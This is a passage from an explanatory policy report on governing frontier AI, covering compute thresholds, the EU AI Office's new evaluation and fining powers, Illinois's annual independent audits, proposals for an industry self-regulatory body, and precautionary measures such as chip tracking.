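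Regularly revising a threshold also doesn't settle what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count the same work twice when a training run fails and they restart it from a saved copy. They also imagine a model above the threshold inventing a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a powerful successor with far less compute. A regulator would have to decide whether the successor counts, and regulators in different states might decide differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports compute thresholds but calls for both a way to update them and further scrutiny of the models they select.

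### Measurement by outsiders

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

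These powers could take the choice of tests and the judgement of results away from the developer. How often that happens will depend on staffing. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's investigation at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks. At that rate, the EU unit could run about fourteen investigations at once if it did nothing else, though METR looked at only one kind of risk in one company. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with developers and expects to keep its formal powers for cases where those fall short (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

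Illinois will instead require large developers to have an independent auditor examine them every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither may have a financial interest in the other and that the company must publish a high-level summary of the results.

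The greater weakness is what the auditor checks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act and of the company's internal controls, and the law firm Akerman describes a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A developer with a weak safety framework could therefore pass every year. It can also change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

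An audit would mean more if the auditor applied a standard that the company had not written. A July 2026 article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, in which case developers would be setting their thresholds together instead of separately. The article's answer is to design the body's governance and government supervision carefully, which is sensible but untested for AI.

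### Acting before the danger is proved

A law could apply directly to models with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. Requiring protections until a developer can rule out the danger removes much of that incentive. Anthropic took this approach voluntarily with Claude Opus 4.

Barnett directs a similar argument at governments. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training what abilities a model will have, so officials may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He wants them to start tracking chips and require developers to report capabilities and incidents while there is still time. Further options include audits, staff interviews and resident inspectors, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

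Some early measures, such as a register of large chip stockpiles, would be easy to drop if the danger proved smaller than expected. Others would have serious drawbacks from the start. Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. This would make chips easier to track but leave universities and start-ups dependent on a few cloud companies.

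Early precautions can also become permanent, because nobody can rule out every danger. A workable rule has to specify what evidence would end them, which makes test results matter again. The developer usually has the most to gain from a reassuring result, so someone else should check it. A small company may also need help paying for the tests, or it could remain under the stricter rules simply because it cannot afford to show that its model is safe.
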